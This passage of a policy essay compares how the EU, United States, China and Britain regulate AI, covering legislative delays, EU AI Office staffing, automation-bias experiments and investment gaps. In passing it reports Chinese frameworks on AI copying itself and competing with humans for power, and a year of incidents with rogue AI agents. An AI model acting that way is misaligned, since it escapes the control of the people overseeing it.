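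China has also been slow to pass a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft on its legislative plan in June 2023. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that a senior foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation. Officials spoke in November of laws on data, computing power and algorithms, but the press reports summarised in AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) gave no timetable. The general law has been pending for about 42 months, compared with 39 for the AI Act. The comparison is rough, because a place on a legislative plan comes earlier than a published proposal, but it suggests that the AI Act's breadth explains much of Europe's delay.

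The Digital Omnibus, a narrow amendment, points the same way, since its eight months fall within the range of the four Chinese rules.

### What the Chinese rules control

The Chinese rules mostly control what AI systems show to the public and how securely companies handle data. Under the generative AI measures, providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that the state considers subversive. A service that could shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before it opens to the public.

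TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, describes what the assessment involved. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 safety risks, ranging from political content and discrimination to breaches of privacy. At least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The provider also needed a set of questions that the model should decline to answer, and the model had to decline at least 95% of them. As a check before release, this is stricter than anything in the American order, but a model could pass it and still be capable of a cyberattack on a hospital.

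China's rules also serve purposes other than censorship. The recommendation rules let users switch off personalised feeds, and in July 2026 the authorities were working on a safety benchmark for data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). According to the University of Turku essay, the step-by-step method lets rules adapt to new technology but can leave blind spots when new uses appear before a rule exists for them.

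Chinese officials enforce the labelling duty. Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned several apps in 2026, including the video editor Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also describes labelling as a main driver of stricter enforcement that year. China has nearly 200 key AI standards, according to an industry ministry official cited in *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026). Two months later, Europe had one high-risk standard with legal effect, but the Chinese figure covers the whole sector and doesn't show how many of the standards concern safety.

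China has so far produced mainly guidance on loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A safety framework issued in September 2024 raised the possibility of future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports the release of a third version in September 2026, which Mills says extends to AI agents and open-source models. These frameworks set out principles and carry no penalties of their own.

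Guidelines issued in May 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are more specific. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. This is close to human oversight under Article 14, which is due to apply 19 months after the guidelines were issued. But such guidelines usually leave officials a lot of discretion, and there is little evidence yet of how officials are enforcing these ones.

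### Whether speed brought oversight

Fear can make a government act quickly, as it did in China, where the authorities worried about uncontrolled speech and had a rule on generative AI in force before most of the world had a draft. The United States has a reputation for taking risks but has not passed a comparable federal law. A comparison of three governments that differ in almost every respect can't isolate a single cause, but the breadth of a law and the number of bodies that must agree to it fit these dates better than attitudes to risk do.

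Moving faster has also had drawbacks for the United States and China. Biden's order reached developers 21 months before the European duties did, but his successor revoked it with one signature. Repealing the AI Act would take a new law, approved by Parliament and a qualified majority of the governments. The Omnibus weakened parts of the Act, but most of it still binds companies in 27 countries, including American developers, whose own federal government asks only for voluntary cooperation. China's rules have lasted and officials enforce them, but the rules exempt AI that a company uses only internally, and some of the most worrying incidents of 2026 began in internal use. The AI Act has a similar gap, because it largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

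A binding rule protects nobody until it applies. This has been much less of a problem for general-purpose models since August 2026, but it remains one for high-risk systems. The bias audit gives a job applicant in New York City some protection today, while an applicant in Paris has to rely on the GDPR and discrimination law until at least December 2027.

The postponement weakened one argument for long deadlines, which is that people benefit early because companies change their products well before a law applies. A company that paid to have its hiring tool ready for August 2026 now competes with companies that waited, and more companies may wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

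## Staff, expertise and the limits of human supervisors

For much of 2026, several member states had not yet named anyone to check whether companies met their deadlines, so a company that missed one could reasonably expect no one to check. Europe's authorities may have too few people with the right skills, and the job may be too hard for the people they do have. These limits, rather than timidity, may explain Europe's trouble. If so, oversight would fall short even if governments were bold and moved quickly.

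### Naming the national authorities

Each member state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify certain products. A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, 13 of the 27 had announced no authorities and 21 had not submitted an implementing law, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*

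Progress was modest over the next ten months. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had named both authorities. Another 12, including France and Germany, had named one or had a bill or announcement pending. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had named neither. Member states were still discussing their appointments that November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

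Naming an authority takes little money or technical skill, since most governments give the job to a body they already have, such as the telecoms regulator. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* attributes the delays in naming one to politics. French ministries and agencies reportedly argued for months over who would get which powers. Luxembourg's bill was stuck in its parliament, and an early election slowed Germany down. This supports the complaint about slow politics more than the explanation that governments lack money or skills.

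It gives little support to the idea of a cautious European culture, though. The nine states that finished include Italy, Denmark, Hungary and Cyprus, which share no obvious attitude to risk, while Estonia, well known for its digital government, had named nobody. All 27 states have designated the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the Act, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Those bodies already did similar work, so there was probably less to dispute.

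The Commission can take a state to court for missing the deadline, though its page on *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* says only that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure".

Capacity matters more once an authority exists. Euronews (2025) reported that Ireland was one of the few states ready to enforce the rules soon after the deadline, which it managed by spreading the work over some 15 existing bodies. Each of them now needs access to someone who can examine an AI system, in a country of about five million people. When enforcement of the bans began in August 2026, the European Commission warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on states giving their authorities adequate resources. In a country with no authority, a worker whose employer illegally uses emotion recognition has no AI supervisor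 to complain to.

### Seventy-two people in Brussels

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Only about half worked in the two teams closest to supervision, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The other units listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office* deal with robotics, innovation policy, health and "AI for Societal Good", which means that much of the Office exists to promote AI.

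Outside estimates of what the Office needs are far higher. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units alone. The Swiss-based think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Both want stricter enforcement, so their figures may be high. But even if all 38 extra posts the Commission has proposed went to the two units, they would have only 110 people. Those posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

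The Office has struggled to fill the posts it planned, so money isn't the only obstacle. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that it had just over 125 staff in autumn 2025 and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have made about 160. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in November 2025 it planned to hire 53 more people because it expected to take over more of the enforcement. In July 2026 it still had only 145 staff. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce an appointment until summer 2026.

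The shortage matters most when officials have to check what a company tells them. In Uuk's summary, the signatories of a November 2026 open letter pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing a company used and how its model performed in safety tests. Officials may not be able to tell from a safety report whether the tests were any good. To find out, someone has to run the model, try to make it misbehave and know which failures to look for. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that the Office should be able to test models' cyberattack abilities itself, and notes that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos.

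The Office can do more than its headcount suggests. In a reply to a member of Parliament, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, the Commission said that most of the Office's safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, up to a fifth of whom may come from outside Europe, and it has a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for strong enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Seventy-two people could supervise a few companies closely, but probably not while also supervising AI systems inside very large online platforms, which is another of the Office's tasks.

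*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that budget limits had hampered enforcement by September 2026. Voss blamed the Commission's working methods, which he considered unsuited to a fast-moving subject. The two explanations overlap, because working methods also determine how long it takes to hire engineers.

### What Britain did differently

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It mainly tests advanced models and studies their risks. By August 2025, it had roughly twice as many staff as the AI Office, although the EU has more than six times Britain's population. The comparison below uses Transformer's 2025 figures.

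| | EU AI Office | British AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 2024 | 2023 |
| Staff in 2025 | More than 125 | About 250 |
| Technical staff | 27 "technology specialists" hired in two rounds in 2024, among others | About 90 |
| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Nearly all nationalities, for many technical roles |
| AI law to enforce | AI Act | None |

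A European aversion to risk doesn't easily explain why the British institute has built more expertise than the Commission's AI Office, since Britain should have had some of the same trouble. Transformer attributes the gap mainly to pay and hiring. The British institute can pay more than normal civil service salaries, while the Commission has rigid pay scales. Recent vacancies at the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime. The Commission employs only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance their nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubts that any formal rule requires this. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the British institute in 2025.

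Bureaucratic caution may partly explain the slow procedures, and someone who blames culture could argue that it also explains the rigid pay scales. It does not explain the citizenship rule well, or the nationality balance, which reflects a wish to represent 27 countries rather than a fear of making mistakes.

The comparison has other weaknesses. London already had Google DeepMind and a large pool of AI researchers, few of whom want to live in Brussels. Britain may also be closer to the United States than to Germany or Italy in its attitude to business risk, which makes it an imperfect stand-in for "European culture". Most importantly, the two bodies do different work. The institute had no AI law to enforce, so it could hire researchers and needed few lawyers. It can find a dangerous flaw in a model but can't fine the developer for it. The British example therefore shows that a European government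 can hire AI experts quickly, but it doesn't show that Britain oversees AI companies better than the EU does.

### Recruiters who follow the ranking

More inspectors would help with public supervision, but human oversight depends on the recruiter using the software. Automation bias, the over-reliance on machines that Article 14 warns about, can lead a recruiter to invite a weak applicant because the software ranked that person first, or to leave a strong applicant's CV unopened because the software didn't flag it.

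The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had roughly 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from a system programmed to be fair.

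The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system led to choices with less gender bias, although the participants' own prejudices still influenced those choices. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

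The participants do such work for a living in two large EU countries, which makes the result hard to dismiss. But it was still an experiment, in which no real applicant could complain and no manager would ask about a bad hire. One reason for the failure is that discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions. Even a diligent recruiter who compares two applicants can't see that the software marks women down by a few points on average. An auditor with a thousand results can detect that pattern, which is an argument for checks like New York's bias audit.

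An American experiment found a similar effect with race. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations sometimes swayed even people who thought poorly of them. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes 13% more often, so small interventions can help.

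Training alone may not stop people from following wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six answers. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for doctors who received correct advice. The sample was small, and because all the doctors had the training, the experiment can't show how much it helped, only that they were still vulnerable to wrong advice.

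*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to gain when the person outperformed the AI and to lose when the AI outperformed the person. This is a problem for a law that relies on human overseers, because AI systems keep improving while the skills of recruiters, for example, mostly stay the same. But the study measured overall performance, and a person who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they stop the occasional disastrous or illegal decision.

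### Does a human in the loop make things worse?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that oversight rules can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight and makes two objections. The first is that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The second is that, because the policies assume they can, a government can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and point to the official who has the last word. If something goes wrong, that official takes the blame for a system they didn't choose or design.

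Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

A common reply is that most overseers fail because they haven't been given what they need to do the job. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024), an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough information about the system and the case, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A tired recruiter who has to clear 200 applications before lunch, and whose manager dislikes delays, meets few of these conditions. On this view, the failures in the experiments reflect bad working conditions as much as a permanent human weakness.

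The AI Act partly adopts this reply by requiring employers to choose trained overseers and support them. It also does more than the policies Green criticised, because makers of high-risk systems must meet separate requirements for data quality, accuracy and risk management. Human oversight alone would therefore not make a biased ranking tool lawful.

Giving recruiters enough time is harder. If the software passes five CVs out of 200, spending two minutes on each of the other 195 would take a recruiter six and a half hours, and the employer would have little reason to buy the software. Reading a random 20 of the rejected CVs would take 40 minutes and might reveal a pattern. Employers could also plant a few wrong rankings to see whether recruiters notice, much as airports insert fake images of weapons to keep baggage screeners alert.

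Even a determined authority would have trouble enforcing good oversight, because it is much easier to check that a tool has an override button than to show that people are relying on the tool too heavily. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that a recruiter may have no agreed standard of fairness to apply. It isn't clear whether the maker's idea of a fair ranking binds the employer. Without a known right answer, it is hard to prove that the machine unduly influenced someone. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove it.

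### What bold politics could fix

If governments acted quickly, they could set up most of the missing national authorities within months, because the delays come mainly from disputes and unfinished legislation. Staffing those authorities would take longer, and 27 countries would be competing for the same experts.

The AI Office is an intermediate case. Its budget and hiring rules are political choices, and Britain's record suggests that a government willing to relax such rules can build a technical staff in about two years. The EU probably couldn't hire that quickly without higher pay and access to non-European candidates, so a larger budget alone would only partly fix the shortage.

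Most of the weakness in human oversight would have remained even if the postponed rules had applied in August 2026. Employers would have had to appoint and train overseers, but the participants in the Joint Research Centre's study were already professionals and still followed a discriminatory system. Article 14 does not require makers to show that people catch their systems' errors. Lawmakers could require a test of this, ideally with real recruiters and planted mistakes, but that would take some courage because many products might fail.

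## What investment figures show about European caution

People who call Europe risk-averse often have its investment habits in mind. Their main source is a report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission in September 2024. Draghi estimated that the EU needs to invest an extra €750 billion to €800 billion a year, more than 4% of its output. EU households save enough to cover this. They saved €1,390 billion in 2022, compared with €840 billion in the United States, but much of that money sits in bank accounts and little reaches young technology companies.

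If timid investors are the reason, their timidity should show in AI, where the bets are large and the outcome is uncertain.

### The size of the gap

Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The rates use rounded population and GDP figures for 2025.

| 2025 | EU | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | At most $15.0 billion | $5.9 billion | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
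| Per person | $33 | $85 | $840 | $9 |
| Per $10,000 of GDP | $7 | $15 | $93 | $6 |
| Notable AI models | 1 | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| Models per 100 million people | 0.2 | 1 | 15 | 2 |
| Data centres | 1,461 in the five largest host countries | 523 | 5,427 | 449 |

The EU's investment figure is an upper limit because the source gives $20.9 billion for all of Europe and, among non-EU countries, only Britain's share is easy to subtract. The data cover venture capital and other private funding rounds for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. They leave out takeovers, stock market listings and what Google or Microsoft spends on its own data centres.

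They also leave out state money, so they greatly understate Chinese investment. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, and in March 2025 China announced a $138 billion state fund for AI and other technologies. The table therefore can't show that Europe invests as much as China.

The model counts also call for caution, because the research group Epoch AI selects "notable" models by hand, using criteria such as advancing the state of the art or being widely cited. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a complete count. Still, no plausible change to the criteria would raise France's total from one to fifty.

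The number of data centres is a poor measure of computing power, since a warehouse full of AI chips counts the same as a server room. *AI power play*, a Euronews article by Batista Cabanas and Heinz, puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at 74%, 17 times Europe's, but doesn't name a source. Epoch AI put China's share of large AI clusters at about 15% in 2025. On these rough numbers, Europe and China have similar computing power per person, each about a twentieth of the American level.

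The gap in private investment has also changed too fast for national character to explain all of it. American investment rose by 160% in 2025 and European investment by 7%, so the ratio between them went from less than 6 to almost 14. A few American companies raised enormous sums, and OpenAI's $40 billion round alone was almost twice the European total. Japan's SoftBank led that round, so investors from cautious countries can evidently fund a company they believe in.

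### Savers and pension funds

Draghi's report put pension assets at 32% of GDP in the EU in 2022, compared with 100% in Britain and 142% in the United States. Pension funds can commit money for decades, so they are well suited to funding venture capital. But the low European figure mostly reflects how countries pay for retirement rather than caution about investing. In France and Germany, today's workers fund today's pensioners through the state, so there is no large pool of savings to invest.

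Differences within Europe make pensions look less important. The Netherlands has some of the largest pension funds in the world relative to its economy, but it is not on Stanford HAI's list of the 15 leading places for AI investment, so it attracted less than about $54 per person in 2025. France, which has few pension funds, attracted $64. A fund in Amsterdam can invest in California, so more European pension savings might just mean more European owners of American AI companies.

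Progress on mobilising savings has been slow. The Commission has proposed closer integration of Europe's financial markets. The National (2026) reported in August that von der Leyen said this could unlock €470 billion of investment, and that governments hoped to agree by the end of the year. At the same business meeting, Laurent Solly, the head of a Paris AI start-up, complained that Europe had known about these problems for years and decided nothing. A year after Draghi's report, the European Policy Innovation Council, a Brussels think tank, had counted only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations as fully implemented.

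### Late-stage money

Europe is better at starting AI companies than at paying for their growth. Investors funded 172 new AI companies in Britain in 2025, or 2.5 per million people, against 5.7 per million in the United States. Americans backed a little over twice as many new companies per head but invested ten times as much money. Batista Cabanas and Heinz put the average first funding round at $8.5 million for European AI start-ups and $13 million for American ones, while American venture capital firms manage about six times as much money as European ones.

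This is the best evidence for cautious finance, though it has a rival explanation. Venture funds grow when their earlier investments succeed, and Europe has had fewer big successes to fund new investments. A European fund manager with $200 million can't lead a billion-dollar round, however willing they are to take risks. Founders respond by going where more capital is available. Lovable, a fast-growing AI company in Stockholm with Swedish founders and early investors, has its legal seat in Delaware, so some statistics may count it as American.

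The EU has concentrated on this part of the problem. Its €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund made its first investments in autumn 2026, starting with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, and the Commission hopes to increase the fund to €25 billion. On 25 November the Commission proposed a separate €50 billion fund that would buy stakes in AI, quantum and other critical technology companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*). Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the bill that would give this second fund its legal basis.

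### The price of failure

Olivier Coste, a French technology entrepreneur, and the economist Yann Coatanlem blame employment law. In *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024), they estimate that closing a project costs a large company about seven months' salary per dismissed worker in the United States, 31 in Germany and 38 in France.

Suppose a company starts five projects of equal size, each lasting two years, and four of them fail. Counting only pay, the five cost 148 months of salary per post in the United States and 244 in Germany, so the one success has to earn about 65% more in Germany to cover the failures. A manager who avoids such projects may be responding to these costs rather than to any special fear of risk.

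This argument fits carmakers and industrial groups better than AI laboratories, which employ few people and spend most of their money on chips. Denmark makes dismissal fairly easy and still has no leading AI developer. But the argument may explain why Europe's big companies did not build AI laboratories of their own. In South Korea, the electronics group LG produced four notable models in 2025, twice as many as all of Europe, even though Korean AI companies raised less than half as much private money as French ones.

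### A divided market and expensive power

A start-up in Lisbon that wants customers in Munich faces another language and often a different interpretation of the same EU law. Clark Parsons of the European Startup Network, a lobby group, told Batista Cabanas and Heinz that only about 18% of European venture capital crosses a border. They add that European AI companies take 30% longer than American ones to close a sale to a business, and that the deals are half the size. They don't explain how these figures were calculated, but most diagnoses of Europe's problem, including Draghi's, mention the divided market.

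The size of the home market can't be decisive on its own. Israel, with ten million people, attracted $3.6 billion of private AI investment in 2025, almost as much as Germany. Israeli founders have long built companies for American customers from the start. Europeans can do that too, as Lovable did, though they become a little less European in the process.

Energy prices matter less than the debate suggests. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that power made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing a leading model. Tripling the price would raise the total by 4–12%, which might persuade a company to train its model in the United States but would hardly stop investors from funding it. Delays in connecting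 large data centres to the grid may be a bigger obstacle.

### The effect of GDPR

The best studies of regulation concern data protection, because GDPR has applied since May 2018 and the AI Act is too new. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. They found that the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount per deal by 39.6%. These drops can be attributed to the law if the two markets had been moving in parallel before it applied.

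Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) concludes that GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of the store and that half as many new ones arrived. The researchers modelled the market with and without GDPR and estimated that the law cut the total benefit to users by about a third.

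These large effects are evidence against the claim that regulation does no economic harm, but both studies have limits. The first covers only about four months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how strictly the authorities would enforce it. The second had no unaffected apps to use as a comparison, since GDPR applies to any app with European users. Neither study measures the value of the privacy that people gained.

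Even if the estimates are accurate, the effect is too small to explain the gap in AI investment. Together, the two drops in the first study would roughly halve the money going to European start-ups. If that loss were permanent and applied fully to AI companies, reversing it would raise European AI investment from $21 billion to about $42 billion, a seventh of the American total.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that regulation is not the main cause. Google, Amazon and Facebook grew large in the United States long before GDPR, when Europe regulated the internet lightly. Bradford instead blames Europe's divided market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and a culture that punishes failure, and difficulty attracting foreign talent. Bradford therefore accepts part of the case against European caution. The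 argument rests on history and comparison and doesn't measure how much each cause contributes.

The AI Act's postponed high-risk duties can't have done much harm to investment yet, except through expectations.

### How much of the gigafactory money exists

The EU's most visible answer to the gap is a plan for seven "gigafactories", data centres that should eventually hold at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The plan is part of InvestAI, a drive to raise €200 billion that von der Leyen announced in February 2025. Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) reported that this total included pledges from more than 60 companies. At a summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, von der Leyen said Europe expected to mobilise about €30 billion for the gigafactories and would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty more broadly, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders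 discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

Very little of this is firm. Private investors are supposed to supply €20 billion of the €30 billion, and the EU and its member states the other €10 billion. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, sets out the EU's half of the public money:

| | Four smaller sites | Three larger sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
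| EU money, first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion |

These are maximum amounts, which member states are to match. When bidding opened in July, only about €1 billion was committed (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026), about 3% of the headline figure. Most of the public money depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments are still disputing. The €500 billion is an estimate of what Europe needs, to come from private investors and the same unfinished budget (trend.at, *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb*, 2026).

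Public buyers will pay for computing time rather than for the buildings. France has promised to order €100 million worth from a site in France, Agence Europe reported. A guaranteed customer is meant to make the project safer for private investors. They would still carry a lot of risk, since the Commission puts the cost of one gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion or more, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026).

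The Commission extended the November deadline for AI gigafactory bids to 3 December after receiving none, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October. This is weak evidence of investor timidity, because the original deadline was still three weeks away, which is early for a bid of this size. By mid-November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies had formed a consortium to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

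Governments caused the next delay. In its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), EuroHPC JU, the public body that runs the tender, gives bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027 so that member states can finish their budget procedures and commit money. The tender had opened five months after the earliest planned date. The complaint about slow politics seems fair here, but it applies to spending rather than supervision.

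If everything goes to plan, the sites will open in 2028 with only part of their chips. The smaller sites will start with at least as many chips as the most powerful of the EU's existing AI computing centres, called AI Factories, and the larger ones with up to twice that number. The total would reach about 700,000 chips only in the second phase. Even that equals about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The new chips will be more powerful than the H100, but Stanford HAI estimates that world capacity has been growing 3.3-fold each year.

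### From investment to oversight

Investment affects oversight first through officials' access to AI developers. Because the leading developers are abroad, European officials depend on their cooperation, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found when it wanted to examine Mythos. The AI Office also has few local laboratories to recruit from.

The EU's strongest threat, closing its market, also weakens as Europe grows more dependent on American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 65% of the European cloud market, according to Batista Cabanas and Heinz. If the AI Office ordered a leading American model off the market, many European companies would lose a tool they rely on and quickly complain to their governments, as American developers know. Stan expects the gigafactories to use chips from the United States, so they would only partly reduce this dependence.

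But home-grown developers could also weaken oversight by influencing their national governments. When France and Germany challenged Parliament's plan for foundation models in 2023, each had a national contender, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. If Europe had five large AI companies, it would have more expertise and better access, but each company would also have direct access to its own prime minister.

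Fear of losing investment also influences the rules themselves. In September 2025, Draghi called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk stage until its drawbacks were clearer, and two months later the Commission proposed the postponement. The missing standards gave the Commission a separate reason, so the timing is weak evidence that Draghi's call led to the proposal, but his authority must have made it easier to defend. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the summit as also putting competitiveness first, even after a year of incidents with rogue AI agents. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, did stress supervision there and promised to return to the subject in February 2027.

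Softening the rules for high-risk AI looks like a poor way to attract investment. Even the Commission's highest estimate of what businesses would save from the postponement is less than a thousandth of the gap between American and European private AI investment in 2025. Lighter American rules on how employers rank CVs, for example, were not why investors put $40 billion into OpenAI.

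## Whether Europeans and their regulators avoid risk more than others

Investment figures are weak evidence of how Europeans feel about risk, because pension systems, the size of venture funds and the cost of dismissing workers also influence where money goes. Economists measure attitudes to risk more directly, by asking people to choose between gambles and guaranteed sums. Political scientists and lawyers have compared how strictly European and American authorities regulate beef, exhaust fumes, chemicals and many other risks. Both kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether Europeans and their regulators avoid risk more than others, since regulators could be less cautious than the public.

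### A sure sum or a lottery

The largest comparison of ordinary people comes from the Global Preference Survey, which covered about 80,000 people in 76 countries in 2012. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) used it to measure risk preference, or how willing people are to accept an uncertain outcome instead of a safe one.

Interviewers first offered an imaginary choice between €160 for certain and an even chance of €300 or nothing. The lottery is worth €150 on average, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should take the €160. They then changed the sure sum four times, depending on the answers.

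Suppose a respondent takes the €160. The sure sum falls to €80, and the respondent prefers the lottery. In the next three questions, the respondent accepts €120, rejects €100 and accepts €110. The lottery is therefore worth between €100 and €110 to this person, who gives up €40 to €50 of average winnings to avoid the gamble. These answers give a score of 11 on a scale from 1 to 32. Someone who cares only about average winnings would score 15 or 16.

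In other countries, Falk and colleagues scaled the amounts to local incomes. Respondents also rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and the final score gives this rating slightly more weight than the lottery. The researchers had picked these two questions from a long list because the pair best predicted how 409 German students behaved when real money was at stake.

Results from German students may not hold elsewhere. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with almost 2,000 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. The lottery question predicted real gambles about as well in all five countries as it had in Germany. The self-rating was less reliable, and its link to real choices matched the German result only in Colombia. People are known to rate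 themselves by comparison with those around them, so a Finn and a Texan who would make the same choices may give themselves different ratings.

The self-rating still has some value. Kosfeld and colleagues found that survey answers predicted differences between individuals, such as who smokes or holds financial investments, better than the experiments did. The experiments were better at matching differences between countries. The two methods seem to capture different parts of what people call "willingness to take risks", and a national average that mixes them is a fairly rough measure.

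### Where Europeans stand

The table shows the survey's regional averages. Zero is the average of everyone questioned, and one unit is a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual scores spread.

| Region | Willingness to take risks |
|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.34 |
| North Africa and the Middle East | 0.16 |
| United States, Canada and Australia | 0.15 |
| South America | −0.03 |
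| South and East Asia | −0.10 |
| Western Europe | −0.11 |
| Eastern Europe | −0.12 |

Western Europeans are a little more cautious than Americans, Canadians and Australians, with a gap of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Western European would be the bolder of the two in about 42 of 100 pairings with someone from the other group, compared with 50 if there were no gap. Western Europe's average is almost the same as that of South and East Asia, but that region includes Japan and India as well as China, so its average can't be taken as China's.

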